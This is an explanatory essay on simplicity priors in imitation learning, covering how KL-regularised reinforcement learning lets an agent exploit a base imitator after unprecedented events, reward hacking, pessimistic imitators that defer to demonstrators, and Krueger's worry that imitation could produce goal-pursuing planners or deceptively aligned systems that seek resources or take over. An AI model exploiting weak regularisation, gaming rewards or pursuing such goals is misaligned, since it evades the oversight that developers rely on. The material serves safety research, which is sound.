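# Simplicity priors in imitation learning and how fine-tuned models generalise out of distribution

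## Imitation, fine-tuning and the two explanations

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of another agent acting. The other agent, called the demonstrator, may be a person, a program or another model. The imitator learns to predict, and so to reproduce, what the demonstrator does. Engineers have used the method to steer cars and move robot arms, and language models learn in much the same way from text that people wrote. Eventually an imitator has to act in a situation that is out of distribution, meaning unlike those in its training data.

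A language model trained on conversations between teachers and students might, when playing the teacher, respond to an unfamiliar message with an empty line. It might do so again when the student writes back, even though no teacher in the data behaved this way. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports a related case, in which a language model playing a teacher fell silent after further training with rewards. One explanation is that imitators tend towards simple behaviour in situations their data doesn't cover, and silence is about as simple as behaviour can be. The other is that something in training rewarded silence. Looking at what each stage of training constrains helps to tell the two explanations apart.

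### What imitation training constrains

Behavioural cloning is the oldest form of imitation learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces it to the late 1980s and to ALVINN, a system that mapped camera images directly to driving commands. Behavioural cloning is supervised learning in which the input is a situation and the correct output is the demonstrator's action. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same method to a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers continue training the model on a smaller set of chosen responses. The situation is the conversation so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

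In both cases training usually minimises the average of −log Q(action), where Q is the probability the model gave to the action the demonstrator really took. This amounts to minimising a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum is the expected log-ratio of the two probabilities under the first distribution, P. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one bit is about 0.69 nats. When P is the demonstrator's data and Q is the model, the expression splits into a part that depends only on the data and a part that is exactly the training loss, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows. Lowering the loss by some amount therefore lowers KL(demonstrator‖imitator) by the same amount.

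The divergence between whole conversations is also a sum over contexts, each weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If students ask for more time in 5% of the contexts, the model's match to the teachers in those contexts has a weight of 0.05. A context that never occurs has a weight of zero, so the model's response to it doesn't affect the training loss.

Contexts that occur in the training data are safer, though the protection is indirect. The loss has no term for probability placed on things the demonstrator never did. But probabilities sum to one, so any probability the model gives to silence is taken from the replies the teachers gave. Giving silence 1% where teachers always answered adds −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, to the loss on each example. This pressure is weak, but it adds up over many examples. It is absent in unseen contexts.

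A model's fallback behaviour, meaning what it does when its training gives no clear answer, depends on the kind of model. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives the solution for an imitator that is a lookup table with a separate entry for every state. It copies the observed frequencies in states the demonstrator visited and chooses uniformly at random everywhere else. The uniform choice is a convention, since any other choice would fit the data equally well. A neural network uses the same parameters for every context and forms similar internal representations of contexts with similar continuations, so training on familiar students also changes its response to unfamiliar ones. Its fallback behaviour therefore comes from how it generalises, and one hypothesis is that it favours simplicity.

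Behavioural cloning has good theoretical guarantees. A long-standing worry is that small mistakes carry the imitator into states the demonstrator never visited, where it makes larger mistakes. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the imitator can still perform well. Their result assumes that the demonstrator is deterministic, that the set Π of policies under consideration contains the demonstrator's own, and that total reward lies between 0 and R. When the imitator is trained with the logarithmic loss on n demonstrations, its expected shortfall in reward is of order R·log|Π|/n. If the policy shares its parameters across time steps, this bound does not grow with the length of the task. But the theorem only covers an imitator working in the environment that produced the demonstrations, so it does not apply to a student who would never have appeared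 there.

### The KL penalty and its direction

Reinforcement learning works from scores instead of examples. The model produces its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. With language models the imitator usually serves as the starting point, or base policy, and developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

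expected reward − β · KL(policy‖base policy)

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for departing from the reference model. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write that the penalty is meant to prevent drift away from normal language, forgetting of earlier abilities, and over-optimisation, in which the policy earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward. Its effect in practice varies. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models with β = 0.05 and with no penalty, and in most of their comparisons the balance between learning the new task and forgetting old ones hardly changed. However, they were measuring forgetting, not whether the penalty keeps a policy away from strange behaviour that happens to score well.

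In this objective the trained policy stands first inside the KL, whereas in imitation the demonstrator does. A case with only two outcomes is enough to show why the order matters. In some situation a teacher can answer or stay silent. The demonstrator always answers. The imitator, having seen limited data, answers 99% of the time and gives silence 1%. By the measure that imitation training uses, it is nearly perfect:

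KL(demonstrator‖imitator) = ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats

Suppose reinforcement learning then turns the imitator into a policy that is always silent. This policy's distance from the imitator is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats, but its distance from the demonstrator is infinite, because the demonstrator is never silent. (If the demonstrator were silent one time in a million, the distance would be 13.8 nats, still three times the distance from the imitator.) A penalty on distance from the imitator would therefore be moderate for this policy, whereas a penalty on distance from the demonstrator would rule it out.

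Cohen and colleagues prove the general version, that a proposed policy and a trusted demonstrator can both be arbitrarily close to the same base policy (the imitator), in the directions that training controls, while the divergence from the proposed policy to the demonstrator is infinite. Good imitation makes KL(demonstrator‖imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖imitator) small, but neither limits KL(policy‖demonstrator), which a cautious developer would want to limit. Developers can't use the demonstrator as the reference instead, because they have samples of what the demonstrators wrote but no access to the probabilities behind them.

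*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a response with exactly zero probability under the base policy stays at zero under the penalty. Imitators rarely give exact zeros, so in practice it matters how small the probabilities are. In reward hacking, a model gets reward through a flaw in the check on its answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that staying close to the reference limits how much the rate of hacking can change, and keeps the rate low only if it was already low in the reference.

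### Prior, posterior and description length

The cleanest way to work out how much probability an imitator should leave on silence in a situation it has never seen is to consider an idealised imitator that reasons by Bayes' rule. It starts with a large collection of hypotheses, each a complete rule for how the demonstrator acts, and assigns them initial weights, called the prior, before seeing any data. After every observed action, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The new weights are the posterior, and the imitator predicts by averaging the hypotheses' predictions under them. If two hypotheses have made identical predictions so far, the ratio between their weights is the same as it was in the prior, no matter how much data has come in.

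A simplicity prior sets the starting weights of hypotheses by description length, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a behaviour in some fixed programming language. Cohen and colleagues use a version due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, in which a hypothesis with an L-bit program gets a weight of 2^−L, so each additional bit halves the weight.

"Say nothing" has a shorter description than "Offer sympathy in the first message, make a joke in the second unless the student has mentioned family, and work through an example after that". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the imitator has a program that describes the teachers well. Adding the exception "with this new kind of student, say nothing" takes 20 bits, and adding the longer behaviour takes 60. Silence then has 2^40 times the prior weight of the longer behaviour, about a trillion to one. No transcript contains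 this kind of student, so the data doesn't change that ratio.

A third hypothesis is that the teachers carry on as they always do. This needs no exception clause and adds no bits, so it is 2^20, or about a million, times more probable than silence. In this example, silence is enormously more probable than any particular elaborate departure from normal teaching, but it is still very improbable. A good deal of confusion about simplicity comes from mixing up those two comparisons.

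Description length depends on the programming language. For a network trained on millions of conversations, an ordinary teacher-like reply may therefore have a short description, even though a program written from scratch would need many pages to produce one. Language models also do not carry out this Bayesian calculation. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this about the model in their experiment, and add only that its training loss is the right one from a Bayesian point of view. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks have anything like this simplicity prior.

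### Three claims about the silent teacher

The weak simplicity claim is that an imitator cannot rule out simple behaviours in new situations, so they are easy to bring out. Cohen and colleagues write that Bayesian imitators should be "*especially* reluctant to rule out *simple* behaviors", and they support this with a theorem about the probabilities such an imitator assigns after something unprecedented happens. For the silent teacher, the claim is that the imitator, as the base policy, gives silence more probability than the real teachers would, and that a modest push is enough to make silence its normal response. The claim does not imply anything about what the imitator does without a push.

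The strong simplicity claim is that the imitator produces simple behaviours more often in new situations, even when nothing rewards them. If that is right, sampling many replies from the model straight after imitation training should produce more empty lines with the unfamiliar student than with familiar students. The weak claim requires much less. It may hold even if the model is silent only once in a million replies, which a few thousand samples would almost certainly miss. Cohen and colleagues do not make the strong claim; they write that simple behaviours are "fairly unlikely to appear when sampling directly from the imitator".

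On the reward account, the teacher is silent because training rewarded silence. The teacher in the experiment earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and an exchange of empty messages always earned a middling score. If reward fully explains the silence, its simplicity is incidental. The silence should then disappear if the scoring is changed so that it earns nothing, and an intricate ritual that earns the same reward should appear just as readily as silence did.

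The weak claim and the reward account fit together without strain, and the mathematics of the KL penalty shows how. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to

base probability × exp(reward / β)

A simplicity prior would affect the base probability, while reward enters through the exponential. Suppose, in the invented example, that silence and the 60-bit behaviour each earn 0.5 more reward than ordinary teaching. With β = 0.05, this multiplies the odds of each by about 22,000, which raises the probability of silence from one in a million to about 2%. With β = 0.03, the multiplier is roughly 17 million, and the probability of silence rises to about 94%. The 60-bit behaviour earns the same reward, but its probability stays below one in a billion. Reward therefore explains why the teacher left ordinary teaching, but the prior is needed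 to explain why it went silent rather than adopting the 60-bit behaviour.

Actual training only approximates this optimum. It samples responses and reinforces the ones that score well, so a behaviour that is never sampled gets no reinforcement, however well it would have scored. The base probabilities therefore probably have more influence than they have in the formula, because they also affect which behaviours are sampled during reinforcement learning.

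The same formula lets us weigh the two explanations against each other. Each additional bit of description length halves the base probability, and an additional reward of β × 0.69 offsets this. At β = 0.03 that is about 0.02 per bit, so the 60-bit behaviour would need a reward about 0.83 higher than silence to be equally likely. If the differences in reward are large compared with β, reward will mostly determine what the model does, and a simplicity prior could exist but have little effect. The prior matters much more when the differences are small or several behaviours score about the same.

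## What a Bayesian imitator expects after something new happens

The 20-bit figure for silence in the last section was invented, but the reasoning behind it comes from a theorem by Cohen and colleagues. The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator at the moment when something happens for the first time. It puts an upper limit on the KL divergence an agent needs to stop acting like the demonstrator from then on. This limit depends on how long a description the new behaviour needs, not on how long the behaviour lasts.

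### The Bayes mixture

Each of the imitator's hypotheses is a program that reads the history so far, a string of alternating actions and observations, and gives a probability to every possible next symbol. For the silent teacher, the actions are the teacher's messages and the observations are the student's. Cohen and colleagues include every program of this kind, so the collection contains the real teachers' habits (if any program can describe them) along with endless variations that no teacher would think of. The prior weights of 2^−L add up to at most one because no program in the programming language may be the beginning of another.

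Write ν for a hypothesis and w(ν) for its prior weight. The probability that the imitator gives to a whole history x is then

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

This weighted average, ξ, is the Bayes mixture. To predict the next symbol, the imitator takes the probability ξ assigns to the history followed by that symbol and divides it by the probability ξ assigns to the history alone. The result is the posterior-weighted average described earlier.

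No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x)

Suppose the true demonstrator, ν, has a program 1,000 bits long. The mixture then gives every history at least 2^−1000 times the probability the demonstrator gives it. Taking logarithms shows that KL(demonstrator‖imitator), summed over the demonstrator's whole life, is at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693 nats. Over ten million actions, the average is less than 0.0001 nats per action, so the imitation is extremely good.

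But the inequality holds for every program in the collection, including one that teaches normally until a certain moment and outputs nothing afterwards. The mixture must also assign that program a share of the probability, and the theorem gives the size of that share.

### Twins that differ only after the event

In the theorem, an event is any condition that a program can check by reading the history, such as "the student has written in Welsh" or "the transcript has passed 10,000 messages". An event is unprecedented if it holds now and has never held before. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that checks for E.

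For each program in the collection, we can construct a twin that checks whether E has happened. If it hasn't, the twin runs the original program. If it has, the twin follows a different policy, π, which is the same for all the twins. Each twin is longer than its original by Δ, which covers the check for E, the description of π and a fixed amount of code to join the pieces.

Each twin is at most Δ bits longer than its original, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Until E happens, the twin and the original give identical probabilities to every action, so the ratio between their weights is still at least 2^−Δ in the posterior. The posterior weights of all the originals sum to one, so the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ. From E onwards every twin follows π, which means that for any sequence of future actions

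ξ(future actions) ≥ 2^−Δ · π(future actions)

The KL divergence from π to ξ is the average of log(π/ξ). That log-ratio never exceeds log 2^Δ, so its average can't either:

KL(π‖ξ) ≤ Δ bits = Δ · ln 2 nats

The inequality covers the whole sequence of future actions, however long it is, and holds whatever the student writes in the meantime.

The 2024 preprint has a division by log 2 in this bound where the derivation gives a multiplication. This makes no difference with base-2 logarithms, because log 2 is then one. In nats, the printed bound is about 1.44Δ instead of 0.69Δ, so it still holds but is about twice as loose as necessary.

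Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that maximise reward, so their π is a near-optimal policy for some utility function U, a rule that scores complete histories. A program for π has to contain U, a general search procedure and a target value. It needs the target because no program can compute the optimal policy in general. The search can only keep finding better policies, and the target is where it stops. For any value v below the best achievable, as the imitator's own model of the environment predicts it, some policy does better than v with

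Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(target) + d

Here d is the length of the search procedure and the joining code, and it is the same for every event and every utility function.

The target is v multiplied by the probability of the history so far. After a long history this number is tiny, but it can still have a short description. If the history contains a million bits of surprise, the target is near 2^−1,000,000, and the exponent takes about 20 bits to write, plus a few more to mark where it ends and to give the leading digits. This term therefore grows with experience, but only about logarithmically. A twin that simply goes silent avoids this term because it needs no utility function or target.

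### What the switch costs

If Δ is 15 bits, the silent twins hold at least 1/32,768 of the posterior, and switching adds at most 15 × ln 2 ≈ 10.4 nats of log loss. The table below breaks this loss down by turn, assuming that the twins hold exactly 1/32,768 of the posterior and that every other hypothesis assigns silence a probability of 1/1,000 at each turn.

| Turn after the event | Weight on the silent twins | Probability of silence | Cost of staying silent (nats) |
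|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.10% | 6.88 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.49 |
| 3 | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.03 |
| 4 | 99.997% | 99.997% | under 0.0001 |

The twins predicted the first silence with certainty, while the other hypotheses assigned it a probability of one in a thousand, so that silence multiplies the twins' odds by a thousand. After two silences, the imitator itself predicts a third. Almost all of the divergence from the base policy therefore comes from the first two turns. The average is about 0.04 nats per action if the agent takes 256 actions, and about 0.00001 if it takes a million. A developer who monitored only the average would see little difference from the base policy.

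This happens because the base policy treats the agent's actions as if the demonstrator had taken them. The same applies to language models used as base policies, because the transcript doesn't record whether a teacher or an agent in training wrote the earlier replies.

For the behaviours in the earlier example, the upper limits on KL divergence are 13.9 nats for 20-bit silence and 41.6 nats for the 60-bit routine. A KL budget (the total divergence allowed in an episode) of 20 nats is therefore enough for silence. The theorem doesn't rule out the routine, because it gives no lower limit, but a counting argument rules out nearly all routines of that length. Probabilities sum to one, so at most 2^30 mutually exclusive courses of action can each have a probability of 2^−30 or more. Sixty bits can distinguish 2^60 routines, so at most about one in a billion of them can require less than 20.8 nats.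 A small KL budget is therefore enough for any simple behaviour but only a tiny fraction of elaborate ones.

### Why simple new events don't run out

An agent that doesn't need to act immediately can wait for a suitable event E. The divergence over an episode is the divergence before E plus the expected divergence after it. If the agent copies the base policy exactly until E happens, the first term is zero, so all the divergence allowed for the episode is still available when E happens.

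Cohen and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 that no environment runs out of simple unprecedented events. If one did, waiting for such an event would be pointless. Their proof uses the event that the history has reached length T. A history reaches each length only once, so this event is always unprecedented, and checking for it takes about as many bits as describing T. Most numbers around a trillion take about 40 bits to describe, but 10^12 has a much shorter description, and so does 10 to the power of 10^10. However long the history already is, some larger number has a short description.

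The complexity of the simplest event still to come does rise eventually, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The mathematicians Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin published this result in 1970. The logarithm of t eventually exceeds this complexity, and so does log log log t, which is only about 2.4 (in base 2) when t is a trillion.

More data helps so slowly because it eliminates only the twins whose triggers appear in it. If the transcripts include ten thousand students who wrote in Welsh, and the teachers answered all of them, the imitator can discard "go silent when the student writes in Welsh". Every twin whose trigger hasn't happened yet keeps its weight relative to its original. Ten or a thousand times as many transcripts will contain more triggers, but some simple trigger will always be missing.

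The practical importance of the proposition is harder to judge, because it covers all future time. A tutoring service that handles ten million messages will never reach message number 10 to the power of 10^10, however short that number's description is. A real system is affected only by new events that happen while it is running, and the proposition doesn't establish how simple the simplest of those will be. The proof needs only message counts as its events, but a real service will also encounter others, such as its first student in a new country and its first message in a new year.

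### What the theorem implies about sampling

The theorem supports the weak simplicity claim but doesn't establish the strong one, which concerns what the imitator does without any reward. With Δ at 15 bits, an unrewarded imitator might switch to lasting silence after the event in one conversation out of 32,768. The proof gives only a minimum for this probability, so the true figure could in principle be much higher.

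The 693-nat guarantee limits how far the imitator can overestimate the probability of silence, at least for events that the demonstrator also encounters. If the demonstrator always answers, each new event after which the imitator gives silence a probability of one half or more adds at least ln 2 nats to KL(demonstrator‖imitator). The lifetime total for a 1,000-bit demonstrator is at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693 nats, so the expected number of such mistakes is at most 1,000. An imitator that keeps observing the demonstrator through millions of new events therefore can't continue to treat silence as the default.

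That rules out the broadest form of the strong claim for an ideal imitator. But it still allows many bad guesses, and it gives no protection in situations the agent creates that the demonstrator would never have entered.

### How far the theorem reaches

How much this matters in practice depends on the size of Δ, which the theory doesn't determine because it varies with the programming language. A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so description lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant may be large. If silence after the event takes 100 bits more to describe in one language than in another, the upper bound on the nats needed for silence rises by 69, and silence is no longer guaranteed to fit within an agent's limit of 20 nats. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, acknowledge that there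 are no clear criteria for choosing a language.

Fifteen bits is also only about two characters of ordinary program text, so the worked example assumes a language in which the new event and the silence are each nearly a single word. The constant d raises the same difficulty. It doesn't depend on the event or the utility function, but the theorem doesn't give its value.

No computer can calculate the mixture exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce an output. Cohen and colleagues use approximations that get closer to the mixture the longer they run, and the theorem describes the limit. They concede that the algorithm is unrealistic but defend it as a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that if such reasoning goes wrong here, developers should be wary of the same failure as learning systems become more careful.

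A twin that goes silent after an easily checked event runs quickly, whereas one that searches for the policy with the highest utility is extremely slow. If the collection admits only fast programs, it keeps the silent twin but excludes the maximiser, unless the maximiser has some shortcut. The argument is therefore stronger for simple behaviours like silence than for reward maximisation, although whether trained networks weight behaviours this way at all remains an empirical question.

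The guarantee of 693 nats also assumes realisability, which means that the true demonstrator is one of the hypotheses. Without that guarantee, there would be little reason to call the mixture a good imitator. The limit on the switching cost holds even without realisability, because the proof about twins doesn't use it. If the collection contains every program, the assumption fails only when no program could reproduce the demonstrator's probabilities. A collection small enough to be practical might easily leave out a human teacher.

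### The pessimistic imitator

Replacing KL with total variation distance, which compares probabilities by their difference rather than their ratio, does not fix the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation constraint, only actions that maximise the agent's reward gain probability, and these are the actions to worry about when the reward is flawed. A KL constraint at least excludes any action to which the base policy gives zero probability, so they keep it and change the base policy.

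The replacement comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. Their imitator has a posterior over models of the demonstrator, like the Bayes mixture, but it doesn't average them. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps a top set. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it:

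probability of an action = minimum of ν(action) over the top set

When the models disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

For example, suppose three models have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The second model has about 9% of the combined weight of the first two, which is above α, so it qualifies. The third has only 1% of the total weight, so it doesn't. When a new kind of student appears, the first model always answers, while the second answers 80% of the time and is otherwise silent. The pessimistic imitator answers with probability 0.8, asks for help with probability 0.2 and is never silent. If it averaged the same two models instead, it would be silent about 2% of the time, and an agent in training could make that silence more frequent.

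The KL guarantee follows in two steps. If the true demonstrator is in the top set, the minimum can't exceed the demonstrator's own probability for any action. In KL(policy‖imitator) the imitator's probabilities are in the denominator, and making a denominator smaller can only make the ratio larger. Therefore

KL(policy‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy‖demonstrator)

A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. Ordinary regularisation does not control the divergence from the demonstrator. If the real teachers never respond to a student with silence, the pessimistic imitator assigns silence zero probability, so a policy that responds with silence has infinite divergence from the imitator, however short its description.

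All of this requires the true demonstrator to stay in the top set. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability that it ever drops out is at most α/w, where w is the demonstrator's prior weight. If α is set to a thousandth of w, the demonstrator stays in the set with probability at least 99.9%. However, the designer doesn't know w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give no general advice on how to estimate it.

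### How often it asks for help

A smaller α makes the guarantee safer, but it also enlarges the top set, which increases disagreement among its models. If α is far enough below 1/32,768, the leading model's silent twin also enters the top set. After the event, the twin gives every answer a probability of zero, and the true model gives silence a probability of zero. The minimum probability across the top set is then zero for every action, so the twin makes the imitator ask for help instead of giving an agent an opening, as it did before.

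These requests have to become rarer. Let θ be the probability of a request at a given step and |A| the number of available actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ |A| · α^−3 · (24/w + 12)

The sum covers infinitely many steps and the right-hand side is finite, so θ has to approach zero. The total number of requests can still be infinite. For example, if θ fell as t^−0.4, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the imitator would make about 6,600 requests in its first million steps and never stop making them.

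The bound is too large to be useful in practice. Because α has to be smaller than w, the right-hand side grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved. They also ran a toy simulation in which the demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three fussy clients. The imitator considers 531,441 models of her choices, and α is 10^−14. With equal prior weights, the bound is about 2 × 10^50. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator made about 487 requests per run on average, or 1.5% of steps, and no client left.

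The simulation suggests that the bound is far too pessimistic, but the simulation is weak evidence about new situations because its environment has only four possible observations and each model uses only the latest one. None of the models can behave normally for a thousand steps and then change, so the simulation contains no twins.

Twins also limit how much the bound could be improved by having the imitator first watch a long stretch of demonstrations, so that the posterior weight of the true model replaces w. Watching first works well if the wrong models soon make wrong predictions, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda point out that it works badly if many models agree with the demonstrator almost everywhere and each departs at a different moment.

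Their other results concern the whole course of events in an environment that never restarts. Earlier theory had assumed restarts, which for a driving system would mean getting a new car after every crash. As long as the true demonstrator stays in the top set, the divergence between events under the imitator and events under the demonstrator grows no faster than t^(2/3) over t steps, so the average per step tends to zero. Events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator also remain unlikely under the imitator, but this bound is loose because it falls only as a power of the logarithm of the event's probability under the demonstrator.

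### Objections and attempts at a practical version

In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do something the demonstrator couldn't. Another replied that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The first reader answered that rewards extrapolate further, because a person can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria without knowing how to get there.

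The objection has merit, but a KL constraint does leave room for improvement. A limit of 10 nats allows a policy to perform every time at a level the demonstrator reaches once in 22,000 attempts. Long tasks reach the limit quickly. In a chess game, choosing a move the demonstrator would make one time in ten on each of 40 turns uses about 92 nats. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. They aim for performance somewhat better than human and not catastrophic, and they don't claim their approach can reach the best possible performance.

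The more immediate obstacle is computation. To find the top set, the imitator needs posterior weights for rival models of the demonstrator, but ordinary training produces only a single network. Cohen and colleagues say that how to approximate their imitator is an open question. The obvious candidate is an ensemble, meaning several networks trained separately on the same data. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda review an existing method in which the imitator hands over to the demonstrator when the members of an ensemble disagree enough. Its developers found that this made the imitator more robust. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the members cover all the relevant possibilities.

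The KL guarantee holds if, for each action, at least one member of the ensemble gives a probability no higher than the demonstrator's, so the ensemble doesn't have to contain the true demonstrator. To block silence, it needs one member that gives silence a probability as low as real teachers would. But networks trained on the same transcripts may well make the same mistake with the same unfamiliar student, and then taking the minimum doesn't help.

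Ensemble-based caution has worked in a related problem, where the uncertainty is about the reward function. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, 2025) represents this uncertainty with an ensemble of neural networks and computes a policy that is robust to it. The policies were cautious in all the tasks tried, without task-specific safety settings. Because the ensemble represents possible rewards rather than possible demonstrators, the method gives no bound on the policy's distance from a demonstrator.

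*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) is the closest theoretical successor. It describes an agent that maximises reward under a universal prior and defers to trusted mentors, who may be people or other AI systems. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After long experience of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue. The safeguard relies on the same feature of the prior that gave the earlier reward-seeking agent its opportunity. When a simple unprecedented event occurs, hypotheses that agreed with all the agent's experience can suddenly predict −L, and its expected value drops. If it drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

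Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if an event is simple enough relative to L, a mentor always triggers it before the agent's own optimising policy does. They also prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, while consulting mentors less and less often. The agent is still idealised, because its prior is uncomputable.

To estimate roughly how large L has to be, suppose hypotheses with a combined weight of 1/32,768 predict −L for ever, and all the others predict the maximum reward of 1. The expected value falls to −1 when L is 65,535. Each further bit of complexity in the event halves the weight of the hypotheses that predict −L, so L has to double to keep the same protection. The largest terms in the bound on the agent's learning errors grow roughly with the square of L, so each extra bit makes the bound about four times larger.

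## Whether a simplicity prior would make an imitator pursue goals

An imitator that falls silent does little harm. One that starts planning towards some goal of its own could do much more, and a program for a planner can also be short. David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that imitation training could produce such a planner without any reward. His argument has three steps:

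1. People plan. A flexible model with a simplicity prior, trained to imitate human decisions, should therefore learn a good approximation of the process behind them, including the planning.
2. The model won't learn exactly the right process.
3. It may therefore plan towards a goal that no human has. Such a system would probably also seek things that help with almost any goal, such as resources, and that would make it dangerous.

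His example is a person who plans only a certain distance ahead, or whose satisfaction has an upper limit. A model imitating that person might learn to plan without either limit. For example, a teacher might want a student to pass this year's exam, and go home at five. A model that imitated the teacher without the limits would try to maximise the student's marks in every future year, and would never stop working.

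A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that runs its own search for ways to reach an objective. Krueger thought imitation was especially likely to produce one, because imitating a planner well requires learning to plan. But he was tentative about the danger and said that mistakes in imitating a person might be fairly harmless.

### Why a goal can be shorter to describe than a person

The first step relies on a rule being shorter than a table. Suppose the data records 10,000 times a teacher chose one of eight exercises. A table of the choices takes 3 bits per entry, or 30,000 bits. A program that predicts each student's progress and picks the most useful exercise might take 2,000 bits, and it can also choose exercises for new students. In the comments on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger described this preference for planning over a lookup table as the core of his argument.

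The same preference for simple programs could favour an imitator that pursues a goal more single-mindedly than its teacher. Real teachers look only a few weeks ahead, get tired, follow habits and have scruples, and a program needs extra bits to describe each of these traits. A program that chooses whatever leads to the highest mark needs none of those bits. If the teacher's planning horizon takes 10 bits to describe, an otherwise identical program without a horizon has 1,024 times the prior weight.

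That comparison assumes programs written from scratch. *How complex are myopic imitators*, an online analysis of program lengths, starts instead from a model that has already learned about the world. A myopic imitator reproduces what a person would do, including the person's long-term plans, but doesn't choose its own outputs for their later consequences. The analysis compares it with deceptively aligned systems, which imitate well during training only because doing so serves a goal they will pursue later.

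The analysis assumes that pre-training has given the model a library of reusable functions, and that fine-tuning adds a short program that calls them. Only the length of this added program counts towards complexity. A model trained on a lot of human writing presumably has a function for predicting how people respond. The imitator then needs little more than a call to that function, with the context and some facts about the person as inputs.

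Even the name of a function takes up bits. In an efficient code, a function that receives a share p of all references has a name about −log₂ p bits long. A function with one in every 1,000 references takes about 10 bits to name, and one used half as often takes 11. Training text is full of human behaviour, so the function for predicting it should have a short name. Text about deceptive systems could likewise shorten the descriptions of those systems. Because of this possibility, the author put the second half of the analysis behind an encoded link, where simple web crawlers wouldn't collect it.

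Under these assumptions, the myopic imitators usually did best. One leading candidate predicts the person straightforwardly, but it sometimes loses because it can't exploit a flaw in how training measures success. The other predicts the contents of the training set and sometimes generalises terribly. The author is "quite confident" that the assumptions do not hold for current deep learning systems, which seem to work more by circuits and interpolation than by programs of this kind. The author considers the method more valuable than the result.

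The analysis is therefore weak evidence that real imitators are safe. But it undermines the idea that "optimise this" must be shorter than "act as this person would", since the second can be shorter once a model knows a lot about people. *Simplicity arguments for scheming* makes the more general criticism that discussions of this kind are often vague about what simplicity means and how training selects for it.

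### What the demonstrations rule out

Even if the unlimited planner has the shorter program, its 10-bit advantage is fixed, so enough contrary evidence will outweigh it. Suppose the hypothesis with a horizon assigns a 90% probability to the teacher going home at five, and the unlimited one assigns 0.09%. Seeing the teacher go home at five once cancels almost all of the 1,024-to-one advantage, and seeing it a second time leaves the unlimited hypothesis nearly 1,000 to one behind. Smaller differences take more observations. If the two hypotheses assign probabilities of 50% and 45% to each of the teacher's actual choices, 66 choices are enough to cancel the 10 bits.

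A proponent of imitating humans put a similar argument to Krueger in an online exchange. The proponent first thought Krueger was worried about human-like planning for a slightly wrong goal, which he didn't think would be catastrophic. Krueger replied that he meant superhuman planning, which he presumed was simpler under most reasonable priors. The proponent answered that for every goal, there is a hypothesis that the person is a superhuman planner pursuing it. But for most goals, such a planner would take over the world or do something similarly drastic. The person in the data doesn't, so the data immediately rule out these hypotheses. Krueger called this a very good argument but was still working out how decisive it was.

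*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) develops the reply further. Cohen and Hutter, who both also worked on the theorem about new events, take Krueger's claim to be that some human actions are most simply described as achieving a goal optimally, and that the imitator will then act optimally in similar contexts. They think this claim relies on two different ideas of competence: careful, goal-directed work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, and taking control of humanity to ensure success. They argue that a predictor can easily distinguish the two because no human has ever done the second.

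Cohen and Hutter also consider a dataset in which people happen to act optimally in a few contexts. They think it would be "curiously cumbersome" for a predictor, which has to model all the data together, to describe people as behaving normally in most contexts and optimally in a few. A dataset of only optimal actions wouldn't need this mixed description, but it's unclear how anyone could build one, because people can't reliably recognise optimal actions.

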